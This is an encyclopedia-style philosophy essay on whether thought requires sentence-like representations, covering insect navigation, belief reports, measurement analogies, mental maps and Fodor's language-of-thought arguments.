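# Must Mental Content Be Linguistically Structured? Representation Without Sentences in Animals and Neural Networks

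## Content, vehicle and format

A mental representation is an internal state of a person, an animal or a machine that is about something, usually something outside it. Cognitive scientists use the idea to explain behaviour. They might say that a rat finds its way back to some cheese partly because a state of its brain represents where the cheese is. In everyday speech, people describe such states with sentences. When someone says "the dog believes that the cat is in the tree", they use the sentence "the cat is in the tree" to identify what the dog believes. Philosophers disagree about how much this habit reveals about the states themselves. Some hold that only a creature with a language can think, or that thinking takes place in an inner code built like a language. Others hold that animals, human perception and perhaps artificial neural networks represent the world in forms that have little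 in common with sentences.

The *content* of a state is what it represents. Its *vehicle* is the physical state that carries the content, such as ink on paper or a pattern of firing among neurons. Its *format* is the way the vehicle's parts and their arrangement encode the content, for example as a sentence, a picture or a map. A biologist can record that food lies 200 metres north of a nest by writing an English sentence, marking a dot on a map or entering a pair of numbers in a table, and an insect that lives in the nest may represent the same fact in its brain.

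### Content and correctness conditions

*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) defines a representation's content as what it represents. Philosophers often specify content more exactly by giving its correctness conditions, the circumstances in which the representation would be right. For example, a state with the content that food lies 200 metres north of the nest is correct if there is food at that spot, and incorrect if the food lies to the east or something has eaten it.

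The possibility of error separates having content from merely correlating with something. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Use and usability* with a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes. The wearer's visual states carry as much information about the scene as anyone else's, since they depend on it just as reliably. Yet the wearer reaches to the left for an object on the right. The natural explanation is that the visual system represents the object as being on the left, and a measure of correlation alone cannot capture that error.

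Insects make similar mistakes. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) let bumblebees walk between their hive and a feeder in a plain circular arena for three days, with a polarized light overhead as their compass. They then turned the polarizing filter by 90 degrees, so that a homeward direction learned from the old lighting now pointed at right angles to the true one. On their first test trips the bees left the feeder in straight lines and searched mostly where the hive would have been under the old lighting. Over ten trips they shifted to its actual location. Only six bees were tested, but a follow-up with thirteen gave consistent results and suggested that the bees had formed a second memory while keeping the outdated one. The early trips look like error in the full sense, because the bees relied on a memory that placed the hive where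 it was not.

Philosophers usually describe the content of beliefs in terms of propositions. A proposition is something true or false that a declarative sentence expresses, so an English sentence and its German translation can express the same one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, theorists agree that a proposition determines the conditions under which it is true, but they agree on little else about propositions. The logicians Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell took propositions to have parts, roughly as sentences do. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker identifies a proposition with the set of possible situations in which it is true, and a set of situations has no subject or predicate.

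Propositional attitudes, a term from Russell, are states such as believing, wanting or fearing that people report with a that-clause. Different attitudes can share a proposition. For example, one beekeeper may believe that there is food north of the nest while another hopes that there is. A want or hope is satisfied, rather than correct, when its proposition is true. Some contents are smaller than a proposition. The concept *dog*, for instance, represents dogs but is neither true nor false on its own.

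### One content, four vehicles

Egan (2013) stresses that a vehicle is a physical thing and has effects, but most of its physical properties are irrelevant to its job. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani (2023), in *The Formats of Cognitive Representation*, point out that the only properties that matter are those to which the reader or the surrounding system is sensitive. On a paper map, these are the printed shapes and colours, not the type of paper. In a brain, they are probably firing rates.

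A sentence, a map and a pair of numbers can all be vehicles for the same fact about where food is. The sentence is "Food lies 200 metres north of the nest." On the map, north is up, and a red dot, marked as food in the key, sits above the nest symbol at a distance that stands for 200 metres. The pair of numbers is (0, 200), in a table of food sites that gives metres east of the nest first and metres north second.

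In *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation*, Lochner, Honerkamp and colleagues (2024) describe a model of the central complex, an insect brain region involved in steering. Groups of cells in the model correspond to eight compass directions, 45 degrees apart, and each group's activity reflects how far a place lies from the nest along that group's direction. For a place at distance *d* and bearing φ, the group for direction θ has an activity proportional to *d* cos(θ − φ). With food 200 metres north, the eight values, clockwise from north, are 200, 141, 0, −141, −200, −141, 0 and 141. (Neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, so a minus sign here means activity below some resting level.) Plotted in order, the values trace one cycle of a wave, whose height gives the distance and whose peak position gives the direction.

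The four share a correctness condition, since each is right if there is food 200 metres north of the nest and wrong otherwise. Their contents still differ slightly. The numbers and the wave specify only a place, so something else has to connect that place with food. In the table this is a heading, and in the insect it might be the reward signal that accompanies finding food, which Lochner and colleagues mention as a possible trigger for storing the pattern. The map also places the food relative to every stream and hedge it shows. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani doubt that a photograph of a face and a verbal description of it ever have exactly the same content, and similar doubts apply here. But the four share a core of content, which is enough for comparing their formats.

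### What a format makes easy

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, supplied the standard way to compare representational formats. Two representations are *informationally equivalent* if everything in each can be inferred from the other. They are *computationally equivalent* if, in addition, whatever can be inferred quickly and easily from one can be inferred quickly and easily from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally but not computationally equivalent, because a person sees a smooth curve or a sudden jump in the graph at once but has to search for it in the table.

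David Marr, a pioneer of the computational study of vision, made the same point with numerals. The number thirty-seven is written 37 in Arabic notation, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic notation makes it easy to tell whether a number is a power of ten but hard to tell whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. Roman numerals make multiplication hard. Every notation makes some information explicit and other information harder to recover.

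In the food example, much depends on the task. Suppose a second food site lies 150 metres east of the nest, and the insect wants to go straight there from the first site.

- With numbers the job is subtraction: (150, 0) minus (0, 200) is (150, −200), which means 150 metres east and 200 metres south, or 250 metres in a straight line.
- On the map a ruler laid between the two dots gives the answer, and the same glance reveals whether a pond is in the way.
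- The two English sentences contain all the information needed, but nothing in their grammar delivers the route. Most readers would reach for a pencil and draw the map.
- With the neural pattern, subtracting the first site's wave from the second's, group by group, gives −200, −35, 150, 247, 200, 35, −150 and −247. This is another wave, of height 250, with its peak a little south of south-east, which is the right distance and direction.

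The wave method works because adding two waves of equal frequency always yields a third wave of that frequency. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex*, a wiring study of the fruit fly brain, suggests this may be why the circuit shapes its activity into waves. In one model that Lochner and colleagues describe, a memory neuron performs the subtraction by inhibiting the direction groups, but how real insects store such vectors and choose among them remains speculative.

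The sentence is plainly the better vehicle when the insect, or the biologist, has learned only that the food is either 200 metres north or 150 metres east. English expresses this with "or", and it expresses the absence of food to the north with "no". A map has no obvious way to do either of these things. Two dots mean food in both places, and a blank patch may mean that there is no food or that nobody has surveyed the area. The table of numbers has the same problem unless someone adds words to it. The neural pattern is the worst vehicle here, because adding the two waves produces a single wave that points north-east, where there may be no food.

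A vehicle can also carry information that the system cannot readily access. Baker and colleagues observe that the signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process them much further before a simple readout can recover the object's identity. Showing that a brain area or network "contains" some information therefore doesn't establish that the system can access it.

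Place cells illustrate why a vehicle's format shouldn't be judged by how it looks. These neurons, found in the hippocampus of rats and other mammals, each fire when the animal is at a particular spot. Researchers often describe them as a map, yet cells for neighbouring spots do not sit side by side in the brain. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani explain that such cells are linked because activity in one tends to set off activity in the other. If this system resembles a map, it does so through those relations and what the rest of the brain can do with them.

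### Four questions

With these terms in place, it is possible to pull apart four questions that writers on thought and language often run together.

1. *Public language.* Must a thinker speak a language that it shares with others, such as English or a sign language?
2. *Sentence-like content.* Must its thoughts have contents built like sentences, out of parts that recombine?
3. *Sentence-like vehicles.* Must the physical states that carry those contents be built like sentences?
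4. *Expressibility.* Can we state the contents of its thoughts in our own words?

Donald Davidson held that having beliefs requires a public language. Adina Roskies has argued against him that animals without language can have beliefs, and *Crediting Animals with the Ability to Think* discusses this dispute. Gareth Evans and Christopher Peacocke assigned sentence-like contents to thoughts, whereas Stalnaker treated contents as sets of situations, which are not sentence-like. Jerry Fodor argued that the vehicles of thought are sentence-like, whereas David Armstrong proposed that beliefs are more like maps. People ordinarily assume that what someone thinks can be expressed in a sentence, but Jacob Beck denies this for animals.

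Fodor is the clearest example of a thinker who holds that thought has sentence-like vehicles but does not require a public language. He held that people think in an inner language with words and grammar, which is neither English nor any other spoken language, a point also stressed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*. A creature could therefore have sentence-like vehicles without ever having spoken. Davidson's claim that thought requires a public language concerns which creatures have thoughts, and it implies nothing about the format of the states in a speaker's brain. A public signal also need not be sentence-like. The honeybee's waggle dance, according to *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects*, conveys the direction of food by its angle and the distance by its duration.

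Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, explains why a philosopher might accept that thoughts have sentence-like contents but stay neutral on whether their vehicles are sentence-like. Scientists label the members of a domain with labels whose structure suits it. They use fractions for temperatures, because between any two temperatures there is a third, and whole numbers for basketball players. Evans gave thoughts sentence-like contents for a similar reason. Someone who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F, and contents with recombinable parts capture that pattern of abilities.

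The pattern of thoughts an animal can have does not by itself show how its brain represents them. Suppose an animal can have exactly four thoughts: that food is north of the nest, that food is south of it, that water is north of it, and that water is south of it. We can describe its abilities using contents with two parts, a substance and a direction, but its brain might contain four unrelated switches, one per thought. Fodor would reply that a shared inner vocabulary explains the pattern better, because separate switches would make it a coincidence. His argument is about vehicles, and it needs more support than the description of the contents provides. Sentence-like vehicles also do not require propositions with parts. Hartry Field posits mental representations that have meanings but declines to posit propositions at all. The literature does not always distinguish content from vehicle clearly.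 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Mental Representation* report that it is unclear whether writers who call a state "nonconceptual" are describing its content or its vehicle.

Whether a thought can be expressed in a sentence is also a separate question from whether its vehicle is structured like one. The wave in the insect's brain is nothing like a sentence, but "food lies 200 metres north of the nest" still seems a fair statement of what it represents. Conversely, a creature might think in grammatical inner sentences whose words stand for properties that no human has a concept of. Beck (2019), in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, nevertheless connects the two questions, using the example of Sarah, a chimpanzee who learned a rudimentary language. Beck argues that there is plenty of evidence that Sarah had thoughts, but that their structure differed so much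 from that of human sentences that words could only approximate them.

How closely a sentence can approximate what an animal represents varies from case to case. Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (2026), in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, had fruit flies walk on a ball while a stream of air delivered the smell of vinegar whenever a fly entered a virtual plume. The flies followed the plume's edge, wandering out and coming back. When the experimenters removed the plume while a fly was outside it, the fly kept heading in the direction that had brought it back before, sometimes for hundreds of millimetres past where it had last met the smell. The flies appear to store the direction of the edge but not its distance. Saying that a fly remembers the edge as 20 millimetres to its left would therefore attribute too much to it. "The edge is over that way" comes closer,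 but it still relies on the human concept of an edge, which the experiment gives no reason to attribute to a fly.

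## Reporting a belief with a sentence and having a sentence in the head

People use the same grammar to report what a dog believes, what a fly remembers and what a friend thinks about the trains. But using a sentence to report a belief doesn't show that the believer has a sentence, or something much like one, in the head. Laying out the steps of the inference from the grammar of the report to the structure of the belief shows where it goes wrong.

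Stalnaker (1990), in *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, describes a traveller called Angus, who wants to go from Edinburgh to either London or Liverpool. Angus doesn't care which, but he wants to travel as few miles as possible, and he goes to Liverpool. When someone asks him whether Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London, he says yes without hesitating. We report that Angus believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London. The inference then runs as follows:

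1. The report is true.
2. A report of this form states a relation, believing, between a person and whatever the that-clause stands for.
3. The that-clause stands for a proposition with parts, which correspond to Edinburgh, Liverpool, London and the relation of being closer.
4. So Angus contains a state whose parts match the parts of the proposition, arranged much like the words of a sentence.

The first three lines could all be true and the conclusion false, because a proposition is an abstract object and the conclusion is about a physical state of Angus. Someone can love a four-movement symphony without their love having four movements. The argument also needs the premise that a person can believe a proposition with parts only by being in an internal state with matching parts.

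Fodor, the best-known defender of a language of thought, agreed that this is a separate claim. He noted, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that complexity in what someone believes does not entail complexity in the state of believing it. He argued for the extra premise in two stages. The first is a schema for belief, on which a person believes that *p* if and only if there is a mental representation *S* such that the person believes\* *S*, and *S* means that *p*. To believe\* *S* is for *S* to play whatever role in the person's reasoning and action makes a representation count as a belief, which philosophers often call being in the "belief box". The schema places a meaningful representation inside the believer but leaves open whether that representation has parts. The second stage adds that mental representations are *compositional*, meaning that complex ones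 have simpler ones as parts and get their meanings from those parts and their arrangement.

*The Measure of Mind*, a book on propositional attitudes, calls the idea that attitudes are relations to inner representations the Received View. Its chapter *Troubles with the Received View* (2007) identifies two general arguments for the view, neither of which relies on the grammar of that-clauses. The first is that the view would explain the salient properties of beliefs and desires, and the second is that successful cognitive science presupposes it.

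Stalnaker thinks the extra premise is not part of what a belief report means. Suppose that Angus stores his geographical information in a mental map, which he consults when he plans a trip or answers a question, or in an inner code whose structure is quite unlike that of English. We wouldn't deny in either case that he really believes that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool. If reports did describe inner form, they would be far more speculative than they seem, and people would know much less about their own beliefs than they appear to. One might object that Angus must form the right inner sentence at least when he hears the question. Stalnaker answers that Angus does have to represent the structure of the English words, but that this is information about the question, and his geographical information can still be stored in the map.

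### A chess program that likes its queen

Daniel Dennett raised a harder case in a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*. The designer of one chess program had told him what was wrong with a rival program: "it thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

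Such a habit could arise in a program that rates positions partly by counting the squares its pieces can move to. Once each side has advanced its king's pawn two squares, White's queen can move to 4 squares from its starting place, but from the square f3 it could move to 15. The program will therefore tend to bring its queen out, but a programmer who searched the code for the belief that it should do so would find only a rule for counting squares.

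If the designer's remark is true, the extra premise fails, because the report describes a real and predictable feature of the program even though no internal state matches the that-clause. A defender of the premise could answer that chess programs don't literally think, but the same thing seems to happen in people. Someone who knows that the match is off if it rains, and then sees rain, concludes that the match is off. In some sense this person believes that one should reason this way. But few people have ever formulated the rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often follow rules of deduction without representing them explicitly.

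### Propositions as a measuring scale

One account compares the sentence in a belief report to the number in a temperature reading. According to *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* (2011), philosophers including Paul Churchland, Hartry Field, Stalnaker, Dennett and Davidson began to develop this comparison in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Robert Matthews later worked it out in detail. When a forecaster says that the air is at 28 degrees centigrade, the number picks out one of the air's possible states. The number is not part of the air and does not make anyone hot. On the measurement view, a proposition picks out a psychological state in the same way, and the state, not the proposition, affects behaviour.

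Only some features of numbers correspond to features of the things they measure. Glauer (2015), in *The Semantic Reading of Propositionality and Its Relation to Cognitive-Representational Explanations*, gives the example of length. To measure a rod, one lays copies of a unit end to end and counts them. A rod with the number 2 is then shorter than a rod with the number 3, and two rods with the number 2, laid end to end, are as long as one with the number 4. Air at 28 degrees centigrade, by contrast, is not twice as warm as air at 14 degrees. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 82.4 and 57.2 degrees, and the first is only about 1.4 times the second. Equal differences do remain equal after conversion, so the steps from 0 to 14 and from 14 to 28 degrees centigrade are both steps of 25.2 degrees Fahrenheit.

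| Feature of the numbers | Holds of lengths in metres? | Holds of temperatures in centigrade? |
|---|---|---|
| One is larger than another | Yes | Yes |
| Two differences are equal | Yes | Yes |
| One is twice another | Yes | No |
| One is even | No | No |

Propositions also have features of both kinds. If one proposition follows obviously from two others, people who believe those two will tend to believe it as well when the question comes up, so this relation among propositions reveals something about believers, while the number of words in the English sentence does not. The dispute over sentences in the head is about whether the division of a proposition into parts is like the order of the numbers or like their evenness. Settling it requires knowing how the scale relates to the states it measures, which can't be learned from the reports themselves. Glauer uses the term "over-assignment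 of structure" for reading more into the states than the scale warrants.

The measurement view is not very informative until someone specifies the scale. Glauer admits that mappings from things to propositions are easy to find, even for the movements of the sun and stars. Glauer also suspects that propositions measure patterns in observable behaviour, not the architecture of the mind. That would fit the chess program, whose habit is visible in its games.

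Crane (1990), in *An Alleged Analogy Between Numbers and Propositions*, objects that the comparison fails because propositions have nothing like a choice of unit. A standard bag of sugar weighs 2.2 pounds or 1 kilo. These are the same weight, and neither number is privileged because the choice of unit is arbitrary. Sentences can vary in the same way, since an English speaker can pick out someone's belief with "Snow is white" and a French speaker can pick out the same belief with "La neige est blanche". But a belief with a different proposition would have different truth conditions and so would be a different belief. Crane concludes that believing looks like a genuine relation, such as being someone's son, and unlike the merely apparent relation between a bag of sugar and the number 1.

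Green (1999), in *Attitude ascription's affinity to measurement*, raises the further worry that the analogy would make belief and desire themselves artefacts of the chosen system of representation. Glauer's view implies a partial answer. Once the scale is fixed, there is an objective fact about which proposition a state gets, just as there is about a pole's length in metres.

Crane's objection is a good one, and it supports the claim that believing is a relation to a proposition. But the original inference also requires the believer's state to resemble the proposition, and the objection gives no reason to think that it does. Two things can stand in a real relation without resembling each other, as when a short man has a tall father.

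### Choosing what to measure with

The analogy leaves open which abstract objects we should use for measuring. In *Are There Different Kinds of Content?*, Heck argues that we should choose objects whose structure mirrors that of the domain. Beck's advice to use fractions for temperatures and whole numbers for basketball players applies this principle. Heck tests several candidates for the contents of beliefs.

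Truth values are too coarse to serve as the contents of beliefs. If a belief's content were just its truth value, all true beliefs would have the same content, and we could not use content to explain why people with different true beliefs act differently. There are enough ordinal numbers (first, second, third and so on) to assign a different one to every belief, but the relations among these numbers do not correspond to the relations among beliefs.

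Sets of possible worlds do better. On this proposal, the content of a belief is the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, in which it is true. If we consider only whether food lies north of the nest and whether water lies east of it, there are four possibilities: both (A), food only (B), water only (C) and neither (D). The belief that there is food to the north has the content {A, B}, and the belief that there is water to the east has the content {A, C}. The belief that both are there has the overlap of these sets, {A}. The belief that at least one is there has everything in either set, {A, B, C}, and the belief that there is no food to the north has everything outside the first set, {C, D}. Four possibilities give sixteen sets. Numbers from 1 to 16, assigned at random, would also distinguish the sixteen contents, but we would need a table to look up which number stands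 for "both".

However, sets of worlds do not suggest why thoughts should recombine, whereas propositions with parts make this unsurprising. Evans gave thoughts sentence-like contents because thoughts recombine, a requirement now known as the *generality constraint*. For Heck, believers' ability to recombine thoughts is the reason to assign propositions with parts to their beliefs.

The principle alone doesn't support a conclusion about vehicles. Beck agrees that contents can be sentence-structured when vehicles are not, as with the animal whose brain held four unrelated switches, and adds that the pattern could also emerge from a large neural network. Heck accepts that structured contents don't logically entail structured vehicles, but thinks the two kinds of structure are harder to separate in practice. On Heck's view, a pattern in someone's abilities is not enough to justify attributing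 structured contents to them. The ability to think that *a* is F must consist of the ability to think of *a* and the ability to think of something as F, and these two abilities must help to explain it. Heck uses an argument from the philosopher Martin Davies. If the concept *grey* helps to explain why I can think both that my laptop is grey and that my car is grey, then those two states should share a feature that has effects, and such a shared feature is already a weak sort of syntax.

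Beck's and Heck's views are closer than they seem. Beck also thinks that a language of thought would help explain the pattern, and Heck's syntax is abstract enough that many physical arrangements could have it. On both views, evidence about what thinkers can do supports the conclusion, and the wording of belief reports adds no further support.

### Worlds without parts, and beliefs as one map

Stalnaker and David Lewis accept sets of worlds as contents even though such contents have no parts. This helps anyone who wants to credit animals with beliefs. Stalnaker explains content through information, and his account doesn't mention words or grammar. A creature's state represents that *p* if, under normal conditions, the creature would be in that state only because *p* is the case. For the state to be a belief, its information must also be available to guide the creature's actions towards what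 it wants and needs.

Treating the content of a belief as the set of possible worlds where it is true creates a problem in mathematics. Seventeen is prime in every possible world, and the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to 180 degrees in every possible world. These two truths therefore have the same content, the set of all worlds, as does every other necessary truth. Yet someone can believe that seventeen is prime without believing that the angles of a Euclidean triangle add up to 180 degrees.

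Stalnaker replies that a person who seems to believe only one of two necessarily equivalent claims lacks information about representations. This is plainly right in simple cases. If O'Leary doesn't believe that a fortnight is a period of fourteen days, he lacks information about the word "fortnight". Stalnaker extends the idea to arithmetic with a child who grows up in a community that counts in base eight. In that notation "26" stands for twenty-two, "100" for sixty-four and "2600" for one thousand four hundred and eight. The child has a belief he would express as "twenty-six times one hundred equals twenty-six hundred". It seems wrong to report that he believes that twenty-two times sixty-four equals one thousand four hundred and eight, although the numbers are the same. His belief seems to be partly about the notation, and Stalnaker suggests that our own simple arithmetical beliefs are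 too.

The reply is less natural in other cases. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus, and on the usual view they are necessarily one planet, but anyone who discovers this seems to learn some astronomy. Stalnaker agrees, but argues that the discovery is also semantic, because what the two names refer to depends on how the solar system is arranged. He also considers the ancient Greeks, who believed that the square root of two is irrational but knew none of our words or numerals. He proposes that we share with them information about representations with a certain structure, whichever language those representations belong to.

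This defence keeps contents unstructured by counting structured representations among the things that beliefs are about. Stalnaker imagines a solitary Martian who calculates brilliantly and never communicates. The Martian could know that seventeen is prime without yet having proved the theorem about triangles. Since it has no public language, the information it lacks would have to be about its own inner representations. So even the unstructured view of content seems to need inner representations with some structure in mathematical thinkers, though not in an animal that simply remembers where food is.

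Heck compares the beliefs that water is H₂O and that salt is NaCl. Both are true in the same worlds and have the same grammatical shape, but they affect thought and action differently. Explaining what a belief does therefore requires the meanings of its parts as well as a set of worlds and a shape. Heck would include those meanings in the content. The dispute is partly about the word "content", since Heck allows others to reserve it for sets of worlds if they grant that beliefs have further meaningful properties.

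The proposal that contents are sets of worlds leaves open what vehicle in the head carries them. One possibility is that a believer has a single large map instead of a stock of separate sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* trace this idea to Frank Ramsey, who compared beliefs to a map by which we steer. Armstrong, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson developed it, and Lewis also took it up. The idea is compatible with physicalism about the mind, and Lewis himself holds in *Reduction of Mind* that mental states are neural states.

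A map of ten towns illustrates the appeal of this view. The towns' positions fix 45 distances between pairs of towns and 990 comparisons between those distances, and Angus's belief about Liverpool and London is one such comparison. None of these has a separate entry on the map. If Angus learns that one town is in the wrong place and moves its mark, nine distances change at once, whereas someone with a list of sentences would have to find and correct every entry that mentions the town. Heck adds that no single proposition with parts gives the content of a map. One could write out everything the map shows as a long conjunction, but the order of the clauses would be arbitrary, because nothing in the map corresponds to it.

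As the food example showed, maps have trouble with "or" and "not", and many beliefs are logically complex. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a concertgoer who believes that if Plácido Domingo doesn't sing, either Gustavo Dudamel will conduct or the organisers will cancel the concert. It is hard to imagine a map that represents this belief. The difficulty also separates the map view from the possible-worlds view of content. On the possible-worlds view, the set of worlds that fit at least one of two maps is itself a content, but Heck observes that there is generally no third map with that content. If all our beliefs were on a map, we would be unable to believe many things that we evidently do believe.

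Defenders of the single map have not answered this in much detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the idea remains closer to a metaphor than to a theory. It makes an exception for Michael Rescorla's work, but it counts his mental maps as a kind of language of thought because their parts combine by rules. The map view is still enough to answer the inference from reports, because Angus's belief about the cities could be part of a map even if his beliefs about concerts could not.

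### What Fodor's answer to Dennett establishes

Fodor had to account for the fact that people believe far more than they have ever considered. Before reading this sentence, most readers believed that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but probably none of them had a representation of this in the belief box. Stalnaker's examples include the belief that 4652 is an even number. Philosophers call such beliefs *tacit* or *implicit*. An *explicit* belief has its own vehicle, which carries its content. Heck describes explicit beliefs as the inputs to reasoning, and implicit beliefs as those a person could infer from explicit ones in a few fairly obvious steps.

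Fodor limited his schema to what he called core cases, in which a belief or desire has effects as an event in a mental process. His slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The belief about elephants therefore needs a vehicle only when somebody uses it, for instance in an argument.

Fodor also distinguished a system's representations from the rules it uses to handle them. A chess program explicitly represents positions on the board, but it may follow a rule without representing it, as long as it never consults the rule in choosing a move. Dennett's program never consults an instruction to bring the queen out, so Fodor's theory does not predict that anyone will find one in the code. The same goes for people who draw valid conclusions without thinking about logic.

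This is a fair reply to Dennett, but it gives up the inference from reports to inner sentences. The that-clause is the same whether the belief is tacit or explicit, so we can't tell from a report whether an inner representation carries the belief's content. In the program that counts squares, explicit representations do cause the queen's early moves, but they are about squares and pieces. Fodor can therefore be right that something explicit has to cause the behavior, even when its content differs from what the report says.

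Some philosophers reject the demand for explicit vehicles. Klempner (1997), in *A Defense of Intentional Realism*, argues that beliefs are real and cause behaviour although there is no language of thought. On this view, which draws on Dennett, to have a belief is to be disposed to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. Every object has one, and it helps to predict how the object will move, but nobody could cut it out of the object. Klempner grants that finding a particular bit of brain that realises a belief would be the most straightforward way to guarantee that the belief has effects, but denies that it is the only way. Fodor's position is more persuasive for a decision at a particular moment, such as Angus's choice of destination, which some event in his head presumably caused, than for a standing tendency like the program's fondness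 for its queen.

Even where Fodor is right, an explicit vehicle need not be a sentence. If Angus pictures his map, sees that Liverpool is nearer and sets off, the map is an explicit representation and helps cause the trip. It is harder to say whether the comparison between the two distances is explicit. Heck gives the example of looking at six coasters on a table. Heck has to count them to find out how many there are, so the number is at most implicit in what Heck sees. Angus's map may likewise make the positions of the cities explicit and leave the comparison for him to work out.

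A vehicle can have meaningful parts without being sentence-like. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the British empiricists held that complex ideas get their content from simpler ones, and they seem to have thought of ideas largely as images. Sentence-like format requires more, such as a division into subject and predicate, and defenders of a language of thought usually add counterparts of "and", "or" and "not". Fodor suggested in 1975 that image-like representations exist alongside sentence-like ones. His main evidence for the sentence-like ones was systematicity, meaning that a thinker who can think some thoughts can also think others built from the same parts.

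## The case for a sentence-like medium of thought

According to Fodor, someone who works out that Moby Dick is a mammal passes through a series of physical states. One carries an inner sentence meaning that whales are mammals, another carries one meaning that Moby Dick is a whale, and together they cause a third state, which means that Moby Dick is a mammal. The inner words are parts of these states, much as the written word "whale" is part of a written sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the first systematic theory of this kind to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, in about 1323. The idea dropped from view in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and Fodor revived it in *The Language of Thought* (1975).

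In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that the best psychological theories of perception, decision-making and language already relied on a sentence-like medium of thought. He also argued from three general features of thought, and in 1988 he and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn defended all three arguments together.

### Productivity, systematicity and inference

The argument from *productivity* starts from the number of thoughts that people can have.

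1. People can think indefinitely many different thoughts.
2. They have a finite brain and finitely many concepts.
3. The best explanation is that they have a finite stock of inner symbols and some rules for combining them, and that the rules can apply again to their own results.
4. So the vehicles of human thought include complex symbols that have simpler symbols as parts.

The series "John's daughter", "John's daughter's daughter" and so on illustrates the first premise. Nobody could follow it for long, but Fodor attributed this to limits of memory and lifespan. Similarly, anyone who knows how to add can in principle add numbers too long to write down. A critic can reply that nobody has ever had infinitely many thoughts, so there is no unlimited ability to explain.

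A weaker premise avoids this reply, because even a small stock of symbols yields a great many thoughts. With ten names and five verbs, a thinker can form 500 thoughts of the form "Louise called Abdel", including those in which someone calls themselves. Learning an eleventh name adds another 105. It would be strange if learning one name meant setting up 105 unrelated states. People also easily think thoughts that are new to them. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in an entry for the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, give the example of wondering how many kilograms of fresh citrus go to Antarctic research stations each year.

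The argument from *systematicity* doesn't depend on large numbers.

1. Anyone who can think that Louise called Abdel can also think that Abdel called Louise, and the same goes for nearly every other relation.
2. This is a regular feature of minds, and a theory of thought should explain why it holds.
3. The best explanation is that the two thoughts have vehicles made of the same parts in different arrangements.
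4. So the vehicles of thought have parts that recombine.

The ability to think one thought tends to come with the ability to think others built from the same parts. Someone who can think that Louise called Abdel may still be unable to think that 56 + 138 = 194, which has none of the same parts.

The third argument is about *inference*.

1. Anyone who can infer that it is raining from the thought that it is raining and it is cold can do the same with other thoughts joined by "and".
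2. This too is a regular feature of minds that needs explaining.
3. The best explanation is that a single mechanical operation detaches "A" from any inner sentence of the form "A and B", whatever A and B mean.
4. So some vehicles of thought contain a counterpart of "and", and thinking includes operations that respond to their structure.

Fodor believed that a sentence-like medium of thought also helps to explain how a physical thing can be rational. A computer can derive "A" from "A and B" by responding only to the shapes of the symbols, yet whenever "A and B" is true, "A" is true as well.

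The third premise of each argument is the most disputed. Terence Horgan and John Tienson, for example, explain systematicity by the need to keep track of objects whose properties change in order to survive. An animal that could think of a particular lion as asleep but not as awake would be unlikely to survive. That may well be why evolution favoured minds that can recombine concepts, but it leaves open what in the brain enables them to do so, which Fodor's premise explains. Other critics, including Dennett, think that Fodor and Pylyshyn exaggerated how systematic thought is.

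### How the generality constraint differs

Evans's generality constraint, the requirement that thoughts recombine, resembles the first premise of the systematicity argument, but Evans offered it as a condition on having thoughts at all. If a creature reacts to its hungry companion but can't think of that companion as being any other way, then on Evans's view it doesn't think that its companion is hungry. Fodor and Pylyshyn instead treated systematicity as a psychological law. On their view, a mind that broke this law is conceivable, and it is significant that we don't find any.

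Evans and Fodor also meant different things by calling thoughts structured. For Evans, thinking that the dog is hungry means exercising two abilities together, the ability to think of the dog and the ability to think of something as hungry. He did not want to commit himself to symbols in the head. Fodor's claim was about vehicles, the internal states that carry content. Moving from Evans's view to Fodor's therefore requires a further claim about what produces the two abilities, such as Davies's suggestion that states involving the same concept share a feature that has causal effects.

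### Thinkers who never speak

Fodor thought the inner language had to come before any public one. He held that children learn what "cat" refers to by forming and testing hypotheses. A child who tests the hypothesis that "cat" refers to cats must already be able to represent cats, and can't do so with the English word because the child is still learning it.

An obvious objection is that the child would need another language in which to learn the inner one. Fodor replied that nobody learns the inner language, because it is innate. Critics found this preposterous, since it seems to imply that people are born with a symbol for carburettors. Fodor did agree that people acquire most concepts through experience, but he denied that this counts as learning, by which he meant testing hypotheses. The psychologist Susan Carey has argued that children can build new concepts by other means, including analogy.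 If so, the inner language could grow, although a child would still need something to start with.

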